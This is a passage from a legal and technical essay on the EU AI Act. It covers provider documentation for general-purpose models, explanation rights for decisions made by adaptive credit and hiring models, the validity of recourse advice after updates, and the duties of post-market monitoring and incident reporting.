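Article 53(1)(b) sets a separate rule for general-purpose models, such as large language models. Since 2 August 2025, their providers have had to keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their systems. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

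The minimum contents listed in Annex XII include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and information about the training data. The list does not include accuracy measurements or a comparison with the previous version. A vendor whose hiring tool runs on such a model can therefore look up how much text the new version accepts, but not whether it ranks older applicants lower.

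The Code of Practice of July 2025, which providers may sign voluntarily, sets out these contents in a Model Documentation Form. The form marks which items are for builders and which are only for authorities. Signatories agree to update the form for new versions of a model and to keep earlier editions for ten years. They also agree to answer builders' requests for further necessary information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. A provider that follows the Code is not presumed to comply with the Act, but the European Union confirmed in recital 41 of the 2026 amendment that providers may rely on codes assessed as adequate.

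Under these arrangements, builders mostly have to ask for information. Neither Article 53(1)(b) nor Annex XII expressly requires a model provider to warn each builder before an update, and 14 days is a long wait if the model has already changed. The vendor should use a fixed, dated version where the model provider offers one and test the next version before switching. Whether the switch is a substantial modification depends mostly on the vendor's initial assessment. The vendor should also secure advance notice of changes and withdrawals in its contract, and Article 25(4) gives it a good argument for this.

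The exemptions for open-source models don't match. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from Article 53(1)(b) unless the model poses systemic risk, but Article 25(4) exempts only open-source tools, services, processes and components "other than general-purpose AI models". Read literally, these provisions let a company publish such a model without documentation for builders, yet require it to conclude a written agreement with every provider that uses the model in a high-risk system, including those that downloaded it anonymously. Limiting the agreement requirement to direct contracts, as Schnurr does, would avoid this result.

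### Four hospital systems and an update to one

In CERRE's hospital example, the risk ratings from System A feed System B, which advises on anaesthesia, and System C, which sets alarm thresholds on the ward. System D uses C's estimates to help allocate beds and plan discharges. Each system comes from a different vendor. After A's planned recalibration, C may perform worse even though no one has changed it.

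Suppose the update moves 50 patients from high to low risk and four of them deteriorate. If C's tight thresholds catch 90% of such cases but its loose ones only 70%, the expected number of missed cases rises from 0.4 to 1.2. D may also plan to discharge some of these patients too early because C has raised no alarm.

| Who would tell whom | Possible basis | Would it cover this update? |
|---|---|---|
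| A's provider tells the hospital | Article 13(3)(c) | Yes, as a planned change, but with no express duty to announce the day it happens |
| A's provider tells the providers of B and C | Article 25(4) | Only if A counts as a system "used" in B and C |
| The hospital tells the providers of B and C | Article 26(5) | Where relevant, and only if the hospital notices |
| C's provider tells D's provider | Article 25(4) | Only if C counts as a system "used" in D, and C's provider has found out |

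The second row is the most direct route, and the wording can support it, because C cannot set its thresholds without A's rating. But A's provider sells to the hospital and may have no contract with C's provider. If so, it would owe C's provider nothing under Article 25(4) on Schnurr's recommendation. His alternative of passing information from supplier to supplier doesn't help either, because the link between the two providers is the hospital, their customer. His approach works well for a chain of suppliers but leaves a gap where a deployer connects finished products.

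A new Article 2(13) could widen the gap. It lets the Commission limit duties under Articles 13 and 25, among others, for systems covered by certain product laws, including medical device law, if those laws protect people at least as well. The Commission must specify the cases by 2 August 2027. Device law may well be as protective for a single device, but the hospital's problem involves more than one device, and the Commission should check whether device law covers that problem before it limits any duties.

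For now, only the hospital knows that all four systems are connected, so it has to ask the providers. Article 13(3)(b)(vi) can help because it requires instructions to specify the input data when appropriate. C's provider could state that it validated C with a particular version of A, and that 30% of the patients were high-risk. If A's provider announces a new version a month ahead, the hospital can run it on last month's patients. If the high-risk share is 25%, the hospital can ask C's provider to adjust the alarm thresholds before the update goes live.

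## Explaining a decision after the model has changed

The people who operate a high-risk system receive instructions for use and update notices. The people it scores never see these documents, but they do have rights, mostly against the deployer.

### What an affected person can demand

Article 26(11), in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to such a system. The lender therefore has to inform all applicants, whether accepted or refused, without waiting for a request. The notice does not have to mention that the model learns, so one standard notice stays correct however often the model is updated.

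Article 86 also entitles people, if they ask, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". This right covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) compares Article 86 with similar rights in two other EU laws.

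| Right | When it arises | What the person gets | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | An Annex III system decides or helps to decide | Notice of its use | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A harmful decision rests on the system's output | Its role and the main elements of the decision | 2 December 2027 in practice |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A significant decision is solely automated | Meaningful information about the logic involved | 25 May 2018 |
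| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit check involves automated processing of personal data | An explanation, human intervention and a review | 20 November 2026 |

Article 86, like the articles on conformity assessment, has no practical effect until the high-risk rules start. A large deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That fine does not cover breaches of Article 86, so the penalty for refusing an explanation depends on national law. The applicant can also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85.

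Both AI Act rights have gaps. If the lender refuses someone because its fraud filter flagged her, she has neither right, since fraud detection is not high-risk. A patient also has neither right if the medical device that misread her scan is high-risk only under Annex I.

Whether Article 86 covers credit at all is disputed. Under Article 86(3), it applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces it for credit scoring. That goes too far, because "to the extent" means Article 86 still applies to whatever the directive does not cover. The directive requires an explanation of the creditworthiness assessment. If a credit officer refuses an applicant with a good score for some other reason, the main elements of that decision lie outside the assessment.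 The directive also excludes most loans above €100,000. Article 86 matters more in hiring, because a recruiter usually makes the final choice, and the GDPR right may not apply in that case.

### Chatbots and generated content

Article 50 sets separate transparency duties. These have applied since 2 August 2026, even though the high-risk rules are delayed, as *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that day. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, and must mark generated images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable way. Deployers must disclose deep fakes, emotion recognition and some generated texts on matters of public interest.

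These duties are the same for a model that retrains every night as for one that never changes. If the lender takes applications through a chatbot, it must already disclose the chatbot, and from December 2027 it must separately disclose the credit score behind it.

### The explanation has to match the decision

The leading case on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment rated her not creditworthy. The agency then sent CK a score that suggested very good credit and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

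The Court held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a formula alone nor an account of every computing step satisfies this right, because most people could not follow either. A national court may accept a statement of how much the result would have changed with different personal data. If the score CK received differed from the one the agency had used against her, the agency had to explain how it had reached the score it used. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

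The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but the Court reads this broadly. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, it held that a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Having an officer approve every score would therefore not free the lender from the duty.

An expert in Vienna had wanted CK to receive more, including the formula and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, all calculated by the same rule so that she could check her own against them. The Court did not adopt his list of disclosures. The lender could not produce a year of comparable scores anyway, because it uses each version of its model for only one day. An applicant could compare their score only with the 2,000 from that day.

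### Explainable models or documented ones?

There is also a dispute about whether the Act requires high-risk models to be explainable or only well documented. Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) says that similar wording in the 2021 draft arguably does not require explanations in the computer-science sense. The final text supports this reading. Article 13(3)(b)(iv) requires the instructions to describe the system's capabilities for explaining its output only "where applicable", which implies that some lawful systems have none.

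*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) takes the opposite view. It derives explanation requirements from the Act's articles and recitals, and ranks technical methods by their potential to meet them. Article 86 is the best argument for this view, because a retailer whose hiring tool produces only a rank will struggle to tell a rejected applicant the main elements of the decision.

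Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision, not of the model's inner workings. A provider may use any type of model, including a neural network, if the deployer can find out what decided a particular case, for instance by running the application through the model again with one item changed. This is demanding for an adaptive system, because the deployer needs access to the version that made the decision.

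Technical explanations may also be poor evidence. Bordt and colleagues examine methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input influenced one output of a model too complex to read. When a bank refuses a loan, the bank and the applicant have opposing interests, and these methods leave the bank free to pick an explanation that suits it. If the system is adaptive, the bank can also choose which version to explain.

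Górski objects that applicants can do little with such output, and calls the result a "regulatory fiction". He prefers a justification, meaning the facts of the case, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them. People expect a judge to give reasons rather than a record of brain activity. But Gyevnar and colleagues point out that a justification shows why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. A lender could write an excellent justification in June that had nothing to do with how it reached its refusal in March, and that would not be enough under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

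Some details in papers about the draft Act need correcting. The "users" in Bordt and colleagues are now called deployers, and the draft's Article 52 is now Article 50. Their doubts about a duty to explain predate Article 86, which the legislators added late. In *Think About the Stakeholders First!*, Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022) thought the draft slightly rolled back the right to explanation by dividing systems into risk tiers. The final Act does not roll it back, since Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR intact and Article 86 adds a right. The sentence they quote as the GDPR's rule comes from its recital 71, which is not binding.

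Gyevnar and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no case law had yet settled whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the dispute back to 2017, when Goodman and Flaxman argued that the regulation contained this right and Wachter and colleagues disagreed. The Court has since confirmed the right but did not settle how detailed an explanation must be.

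### Refused in March, asking in June

Suppose the lender refuses an applicant on 14 March 2029 and she asks for an explanation on 12 June, after 90 model updates. The lender could explain the March model, which refused her, or the June model, which is in use when she asks.

There is some reason to explain the decision using the June model. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on access requests tell firms to answer from the data they hold when the request arrives. The June model would also assess any new application, which may be what the applicant cares about most.

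The wording of the laws favours giving the reasons from March. Article 86 refers to the decision "taken", and the Court to the principles "actually applied". The Board's rule concerns which personal data a firm must disclose, and it does not turn an old decision into a new one. The Court did not consider models that change, but a lender that gave June's reasons would be doing much the same as the agency that sent CK a score nobody had used against her.

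The June model becomes relevant if she asks for a review, which Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive allows. The lender should then check whether the March decision was sound at the time, and also assess her on current information. If it only ran the June model, it might grant the loan without discovering that it had misread her income in March.

The lender can prepare by storing the reasons at the time of each decision. With 20 attributes, 2,000 applicants a day and eight bytes per figure, this takes about 117 MB a year. Storing the reasons then also prevents the lender from choosing convenient ones later. The lender still needs a snapshot of the March model to answer new questions, such as what would have happened with a smaller loan, because the stored reasons don't cover them.

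### One applicant, two sets of reasons

A simple points score shows how much the choice of version matters. Let i be monthly income and d monthly debt payments, both in hundreds of euros, and let y be years in the current job. An applicant needs 50 points.

- March: score = 12 + 2i − 2d + 2y
- June: score = 48 + i − 5d + 2y

Between the two dates, the model came to treat high debt payments as a stronger sign of default. The table compares the applicant with a typical accepted borrower, who scores 60 under both versions.

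| | Applicant | Typical borrower | Points lost in March | Points lost in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €2,000 | €2,400 | 8 | 4 |
| Debt payments | €600 | €400 | 4 | 10 |
| Years in job | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Score | | 60 | 46 | 44 |

Both versions of the model refuse the applicant. In March the main reason is her income, and in June it is her debt payments, although nothing about her has changed. A single split in the lender's decision tree can cause such a switch overnight.

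Such reasons also depend on whom the lender compares her with. Suppose the comparison is with the average applicant, who earns €2,100, pays €300 on debts and has been in the job for three years. In March, she would then lose two points for income and six for debt payments, so the main reason changes while the model stays the same. Bordt and colleagues worry about this freedom to choose the comparison. The lender can remove it by fixing the comparison group in advance and recording it with the score.

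### Why advice expires

The Court suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, which avoids this problem because it needs no comparison group. Under the March model, the applicant is four points short, and each additional €100 of income adds two points. The lender can truthfully write that she would have got the loan if she had earned €200 more.

Suppose she negotiates a raise of €200 and applies again in June. Her score is now 44 + 1 × 2 = 46, and the lender refuses her again. She would have needed €600 more. If she had instead cut her debt payments by €200, which was worth the same four points in March, her June score would have been 54.

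Researchers use the term "recourse" for advice on what a person could change to get a better decision from a model. In 2020, Kaivalya Rawal, Ece Kamar and Himabindu Lakkaraju found that retraining a model on data from a later period, data from another place or corrected data could invalidate this advice. They also proved a trade-off between keeping the required changes small and keeping the advice valid. Advice that requires the smallest change takes an applicant exactly to the pass mark, so even a slight change in the model can leave her below it.

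Very small changes in the data can invalidate advice on how to get a different decision. In 2022, Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues studied what happens when people use their right to have their data erased, and found that removing two training records invalidated up to 95% of the recommendations from popular methods. This is a worst case, because the researchers searched for the most damaging records. Two random requests would usually invalidate far fewer recommendations. In 2021, Emily Black and colleagues found that advice from neural networks often failed after a retraining that differed only in its random starting values or in a single record.

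One remedy is to give more cautious advice. In 2021, Sohini Upadhyay, Shalmali Joshi and Lakkaraju proposed searching for the cheapest change that still works under the worst model within a set distance of the current one. For a linear score with weights w, this means choosing new data x′ so that

w · x′ − ρ‖x′‖ ≥ pass mark,

where ρ is the largest expected change in the weights and any constant in the score stays fixed. Their advice survived updates more often than that of standard methods. It also asks more of people. To be safe against the June model, the lender would have had to tell the applicant to earn €600 more, three times what the March model required. Black and colleagues found, moreover, that a larger change was not a reliable safeguard for neural networks.

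In 2022, Ferrario and Michele Loi suggested another remedy, which is to add the promised cases to the training data, labelled with the promised result, so that later versions learn to produce that result. In their simulations, this made advice more likely to remain valid after the model changed. The lender, though, would be training on repayments that never happened, which fits badly with Article 10's requirement that data be as free of errors as possible.

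Advice can also fail because too many people follow it. In 2023, João Fonseca and colleagues simulated people competing for a limited number of places and found that advice remained reliable in only a small set of the conditions they tried. If a hiring tool shortlists 200 people and 300 rejected applicants all take the recommended course, at least 100 of them will still not be shortlisted, even if the model never changes.

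The lender could promise to honour its advice for 90 days by scoring returning applicants with the old snapshot of the model, but it would need to exclude anyone whose current assessment clearly fails the Consumer Credit Directive's test of likely repayment. At a minimum, the lender should date its advice and warn that the model changes. No provision expressly requires the warning, but without it an applicant could take advice that was correct in March as a promise that still holds in June.

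### Ranking the inputs of a changing model

Other methods track which inputs matter to the model as a whole. Permutation importance measures how much a model's error grows when the values of one input are shuffled between people. The ordinary version needs a fixed model and a stored data set. Fabian Fumagalli, Maximilian Muschalik and colleagues published a version for data streams in 2023, incremental permutation feature importance (iPFI), which works as follows:

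1. A record with a known result arrives, and the current model predicts it.
2. The program replaces one attribute, such as debt burden, with the value from a randomly chosen earlier record, and predicts again.
3. It calculates Δ, the error of the second prediction minus the error of the first.
4. It updates the running estimate: new importance = (1 − α) × old importance + α × Δ.

The smoothing factor α determines how quickly older observations lose weight in the estimate. Suppose the estimated importance of debt burden is 0.0020, and a borrower whom the model gave a 10% risk defaults. The squared error is 0.81. With another borrower's lower debt burden, the model would have predicted 3% and the squared error would have been 0.94, so the difference, Δ, is 0.13. This single default raises the importance to 0.0021 if α is 0.001, and to 0.0033 if α is 0.01.

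At α = 0.01, a record loses half its weight after 69 more records, and at the lender's default rate only two or three of those would be defaults. To give the latest month's results half the weight, the lender would need an α of about 0.00002, and the ranking would lag weeks behind the model. The ranking would also describe last year's borrowers, as the lender's accuracy figures do.

The method takes little computation. With 20 attributes, it needs 21 predictions per record, or 21,000 a night for the lender, and a small store of earlier records. Its main weakness is that it can make attributes with overlapping information look unimportant. If income and rent contain much the same information, shuffling one does little harm because the model still has the other.

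SAGE, which Ian Covert, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2020, deals with this by dividing the credit among the attributes. It reveals them to the model one at a time in random order, credits each with the resulting fall in error, and averages over many orders. In 2023, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues adapted SAGE to streams as iSAGE, which draws one new order per record and smooths the results as iPFI does. If iSAGE fills in the hidden attributes with values from five earlier records, it needs about 100 predictions per record.

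The researchers tested both methods on standard data sets and on streams with artificial drift, made, for example, by swapping the values of two attributes partway through. When the model stayed fixed, the running estimates came close to those of the ordinary methods. After drift, they followed the change in the model, and as expected, estimates that adapted faster were noisier.

A lender can use such a ranking to notice that its standard explanation texts are out of date, but not to explain a refusal. Suppose incomes typically differ from the average by €600 and debt payments by €200. Under the March score, these differences change results by about 12 points for income and only four for debt payments, so income ranks first. A man who earns €2,400, pays €1,000 on debts and has been in his job for four years scores 48, which is 12 points below the typical borrower, entirely because of his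 debts. The lender would give him the wrong reason for his refusal if it told him that income matters most, even though that is true of the model overall.

Some national courts used to accept such general answers. Górski reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required firms to disclose only the weights that apply across all cases. That approach is hard to maintain after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which the Court of Justice held that the right to an explanation also covers the result of the individual decision.

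## The duty to monitor after deployment

An applicant who receives a correct explanation can contest her own refusal, but she can't see that the model is refusing more people like her each month. That trend shows up only when many decisions are examined together, and Article 72 gives this task to the provider.

### What Article 72 requires

The provider of a high-risk AI system must set up and document a post-market monitoring system that is proportionate to the technology and its risks. It must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether it continuously complies with the high-risk requirements. A hiring vendor doesn't meet this standard if it waits for its twelve retailers to complain, or looks only at whichever retailer happened to send figures that month.

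The Act's requirements include effective human oversight as well as accuracy. Suppose the lender's credit officers overrule 5% of scores in the first year and 0.1% in the third. Either the model has improved or the officers have stopped checking it, and the lender needs to find out which. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. In CERRE's hospital, that would include how a recalibrated risk rating affects the alarms on the ward.

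The provider works from a monitoring plan, which Article 72(3) makes part of the technical documentation. The lender needs this plan in addition to its change plan, which determines whether tonight's update may go live. The monitoring plan sets out how the lender will learn what effects the released versions had on the people they scored.

### From a recruiter's suspicion to an authority

Suppose the hiring tool previously shortlisted 200 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men at one retailer. On 3 April 2028, a recruiter notices that it now shortlists 120 women and 280 men.

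Article 26(5) requires the retailer, as deployer, to monitor the tool according to the instructions for use. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the retailer must stop using it and inform the vendor and the authority without undue delay. If the retailer identifies a serious incident, it must inform the vendor immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

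The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines "immediately" as within 24 hours, so the retailer should inform the vendor by 4 April. If the vendor does not answer within 24 hours, it counts as unreachable under the draft, and the provider's reporting duties pass to the retailer. A retailer that writes to the vendor on a Friday evening could therefore become responsible by Saturday night for investigating a model it cannot inspect.

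Article 20(1) requires the vendor to correct, disable, withdraw or recall the tool as soon as the vendor has reason to think it breaks the Act's rules. The vendor must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. Because the twelve copies learn separately, the vendor should warn all the retailers and test each copy.

If the case is a serious incident, the vendor must also report it under Article 73 as soon as it has established that the tool caused the harm or probably did. The Act sets outer limits, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident:

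| Type of serious incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other | 15 days |

A vendor that learns of the incident on 4 April ordinarily has until 19 April to report it. The deadline is 6 April if the incident is also a widespread infringement, for example because the same unlawful practice harms people's collective interests in three member states at once. If the vendor doesn't yet know enough for a complete report, it can send an incomplete one first.

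The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall. It must also notify the Commission and, if the incident concerns fundamental rights, the national bodies that protect them.

The 2026 amendment changed who receives reports about some systems. A vendor that also developed the language model its tool runs on generally reports to the Commission's AI Office. Under the new Article 75(1a), the AI Office forwards the information to the authority in the vendor's home country. If an Irish vendor's tool turned away women in Portugal, the AI Office would tell the Irish authority, but the paragraph does not mention the Portuguese one.

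The penalties differ too. Article 99(4), which sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, does not list Article 73, so national law sets the penalty for a missed report. The new Article 75c, however, lets the AI Office impose fines on that scale for any infringement by the providers it supervises.

### Preserving evidence while the model learns

Article 73(6) requires the vendor to investigate without delay. During the investigation, the vendor must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the draft guidance, such alterations include updating software, changing configurations and overwriting training data.

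This is a problem for a tool that updates itself every night. By 19 April, the tool would have changed fifteen times since it ranked the women lower. The article restricts only alterations made as part of an investigation, so it doesn't cover routine updates. But the European Commission would extend the duty to notify to any change that could impair the authorities' assessment, which can include a routine update.

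The vendor's best course is to save a complete snapshot of the model, the logs and the recent training records on the first day, so that later updates do not destroy evidence an investigator would need. Without a snapshot, the vendor has to either leave a discriminatory tool running or overwrite the evidence. After saving one, the vendor can send a short initial report and restore an older version the same afternoon, which satisfies both the duty to inform the authorities first and the duty to correct immediately.

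### Is a slow decline a serious incident?

The recruiter noticed a large shift in one place. Adaptive systems can also get worse a little at a time, and the Act's definition fits that less well. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
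- infringement of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on reporting serious incidents by 2 August 2025, but published only a draft that September. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. That month, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The draft has visible gaps, including a passage on when a provider should involve a notified body that breaks off after the word "if".

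Sources also give different dates for when reporting starts. The *Article 73* entry on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka gives December 2027 and August 2028. Only the later dates matter in practice, because the high-risk rules start then.

A slow decline can count as a malfunction under the draft, which lists "significant drops in accuracy" as an example. The draft also counts a system as malfunctioning if it performs worse than the provider stated in the technical documentation. Suppose the lender's ranking accuracy starts at 78% and falls by 0.2 points a month. If the lender stated a minimum of 76%, the model falls below it in the eleventh month and malfunctions, even without a sudden drop. If the lender had stated a minimum of 70%, the same decline would have taken 40 months to reach it. Because the draft gives no figure for a "significant" drop, a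 provider that promises lower accuracy has fewer malfunctions.

The malfunction must also have caused the harm, but under the draft the cause can be indirect. In one of its examples, a lender refuses a loan after a credit score wrongly marks the applicant as unreliable.

The main obstacle to treating the decline as a serious incident is the kind of harm it causes. A refused loan does not kill anyone, disrupt infrastructure or, in the draft's sense, damage property. That leaves fundamental rights, where the European Commission would require reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". If the decline caused ten additional wrong refusals a day, spread evenly over all kinds of applicant, 3,650 people a year would lose a loan they should have had. This would probably not be a serious incident, because the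 model would not be discriminating against anyone. If the same refusals fell mainly on people from certain neighbourhoods, the case would resemble one of the draft's examples of a reportable infringement.

If the AI Act itself counts as a law intended to protect fundamental rights, any breach of its accuracy requirement that resulted from a malfunction would be a serious incident, which would close this gap. But the word "serious" would then mean almost nothing, and the draft guidance reads the definition narrowly to prevent that. The Commission reasons that authorities would otherwise receive a stream of reports that need no action. However, its phrase "on a large scale" is not in Article 3(49), and guidance cannot change the article.

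The draft does not define "large scale", which matters most when harm is thinly spread. Suppose every copy of the hiring tool drifts and shortlists 175 of 1,000 women instead of 200. Each of the twelve retailers then shortlists 25 fewer women, 300 in total, and nobody can identify which women lost a place. The vendor should count the shortfall across all copies, because the draft's first stated objective is an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. If each retailer's 25 counted separately, the pattern might never become reportable.

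Article 20 covers some of what Article 73 misses. It requires the provider to correct any breach of the Act, whether or not anyone has been harmed. If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 20(2) requires the provider to investigate the causes immediately and inform the authorities. A lender whose accuracy has fallen to 75% must therefore repair the model, but it has to tell the authority only if it concludes that the decline creates such a risk, so the authority may never learn of the 3,650 refusals.

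### The monitoring template

The original Article 72(3) required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan and a list of the elements every plan must contain. The 2026 amendment removed that power. The Commission must now publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III systems start. The article refers only to "a template", while the word "voluntary" appears in recital 41.

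In that recital, the European Union reasons that the Commission should impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and that providers will have more flexibility to tailor monitoring to their organisation.

However, the resulting plans may not be comparable. One hiring vendor might measure every month how many women and men its tool shortlists, while another might measure once a year how often recruiters agree with its tool's ranking overall. Both could report steady figures for years, and an authority could not tell from them which tool had become worse for women. More generally, Ferrario recommends standardised, auditable records that allow comparison over time and between deployments.

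Flexibility is a good reason not to prescribe what providers measure, since running a power grid and assessing credit have little in common. It is a weaker reason to drop the list of elements a monitoring plan must contain, because every provider could state what it measures, for which groups, how often, with whose data, and at what value it will act. A voluntary template can cover the same information, but the providers with the weakest plans have the most reason not to use it.

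Article 72(4) lets some providers, including financial institutions and makers of products covered by Section A of Annex I, build their monitoring into plans they already have under other EU laws. The amendment did not remove the paragraph's wording that they do so "using the template". Read literally, the template is optional for the hiring vendor but required for a bank that builds its monitoring into an existing plan.

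### The provider has the duty, the deployer has the data

The hiring vendor may know how its tool ranked each applicant, but only the retailer knows whom it hired and who left after a month. Under Article 72(2), performance data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant". Neither provision specifies how often the retailer must send data or how finely it must break them down by job or group. The written agreement under Article 25(4) doesn't fill this gap, because it covers a provider's suppliers and not its customers. Unless the two firms settle these points in their contract, the vendor may be unable to perform its monitoring duty.

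In Ferrario's triage example, a provider that tracked only accuracy would have missed a problem with its system's explanations. The provider had licensed the system to twelve institutions. The hospital's engineers changed the system through a software interface, outside the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy stayed stable, but during a review of patient charts, clinicians saw that the explanations had become circular and no longer helped them in conversations with families.

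The provider's best tool for monitoring is the instructions for use, because Article 26(5) requires deployers to base their monitoring on them. The vendor could instruct each retailer to send six numbers a month for each type of job: the number of women and of men who applied, were shortlisted and were hired. A retailer that ignored that instruction would breach its own duties under Article 26. The numbers contain no names, and the vendor could add them up across all twelve retailers.

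A vendor that asks retailers for monthly figures may lose customers to one that asks for nothing. Retailers have little reason to volunteer evidence that they have been using a biased tool, and the vendor may prefer not to receive it, since the reporting period starts when the vendor learns of an incident. Requiring all vendors to collect figures at a minimum frequency would remove this commercial disadvantage.

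The lender has no such conflict with a customer because it is both provider and deployer. If it is a regulated financial institution, Article 26(5) deems it to have met its monitoring duty as a deployer when it complies with the governance rules in financial services law. How closely anyone monitors the model then depends partly on those rules.

### What device and banking rules specify

The EU's rules on medical devices and on banks' capital are more specific than the AI Act about how to monitor:

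| | AI Act | Medical devices | Banks' own capital models |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often? | Not specified | A safety report at least every one or two years for all but the lowest-risk devices | At least once a year |
| Must there be a threshold? | Not expressly | Yes, in the monitoring plan | Yes, an expected range of defaults for each risk grade |
| What happens in a slow decline? | A report if it amounts to a serious incident or a risk | A report if minor incidents increase significantly | An analysis of the deviation and, if defaults stay too high, higher risk estimates |

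The Medical Device Regulation (EU) 2017/745 defines an incident to include any "deterioration in the characteristics or performance" of a device, as the European Commission notes in its draft. Under that regulation, an incident can also be serious if it *might* have led to death or serious harm, whereas the AI Act requires that the harm occurred.

Article 88 of that regulation covers harm spread across many patients. A manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and the resulting risk to people may be unacceptable. It must define the expected frequency, the statistical method and the observation period in advance. For example, if a scanner's software used to miss 10 of every 100 tumours and now misses 12, no doctor can tell which two patients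 the decline has harmed, but the manufacturer can detect and report the increase. For medical devices, Article 73(10) of the AI Act requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights, so it leaves such cases to device law. Hiring tools and credit scores have no equivalent trend-reporting requirement.

Article 185 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, Regulation (EU) No 575/2013, requires banks that calculate their capital requirements with their own models to compare predicted with actual defaults. The European Central Bank's 2019 reporting instructions add a yearly test of whether a model's ranking accuracy has fallen since its initial validation. The lender could adopt that test almost unchanged.

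Its purpose is different, though. A banking supervisor wants to know whether the bank holds enough capital, so the central bank's test of predicted defaults is designed to detect underestimated risk. If a model predicts that 6% of a group will default and only 4% do, the bank holds more capital than it needs and passes. But a lender that refuses applicants above 5% would turn down an applicant from this group because of that error. A bank that monitored a credit score only with its capital tests would therefore miss the mistakes that matter most under the AI Act.

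## What monitoring can detect and how soon

Article 72 requires the lender to monitor its model, but the lender can't measure the model's errors until it has repayment results, which take a year. Until then, it can track the model's inputs (who applies) and outputs (the risks it predicts).

### Inputs, outputs and errors

The lender's default rate can rise from 3.6% to 5.2% either because more heavily indebted people borrow or because rising interest rates make the same borrowers riskier. If the model is frozen, monitoring would record the following:

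| What the lender monitors | More heavily indebted borrowers | Same borrowers, higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: share of heavily indebted borrowers | Rises from 20% to 40% | Stays at 20% |
| Outputs: average predicted risk | Rises from 3.6% to 5.2% | Stays at 3.6% |
| Errors: predicted and actual defaults | 5.2% and 5.2% | 3.6% and 5.2% |

The inputs and outputs move when the model is still right, and stay still when it is wrong.

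Banks often measure input shifts with the population stability index (PSI). It divides a quantity into bands and compares each band's current share, a, with its earlier share, e:

PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a/e).

A common rule raises an alarm when the PSI exceeds 0.2. When the share of heavily indebted borrowers doubles, the PSI is 0.2 × ln 2 − 0.2 × ln 0.75 = 0.196, so this large shift would narrowly miss the threshold. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls such thresholds heuristics without theoretical grounding or known reliability.

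Solozobov also tested how much a firm can detect while it waits for outcomes. The experiment added artificial drift to a set of about 590,000 transactions used in fraud research and simulated waits of 30 to 180 days. A combination of indicators that need no outcomes detected drift every time the inputs changed, but missed drift that changed only the relation between the inputs and fraud.

Input monitoring is most useful for finding broken data. If a link to the credit bureau fails and the system records everyone's debts as zero, the lender can notice the next morning. But the size of a shift in the inputs is a poor guide to how much it harms the model's performance. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that a model may perform almost as well when a whole group of columns goes missing, yet much worse when one important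 input is slightly out of date.

### Two drift detectors

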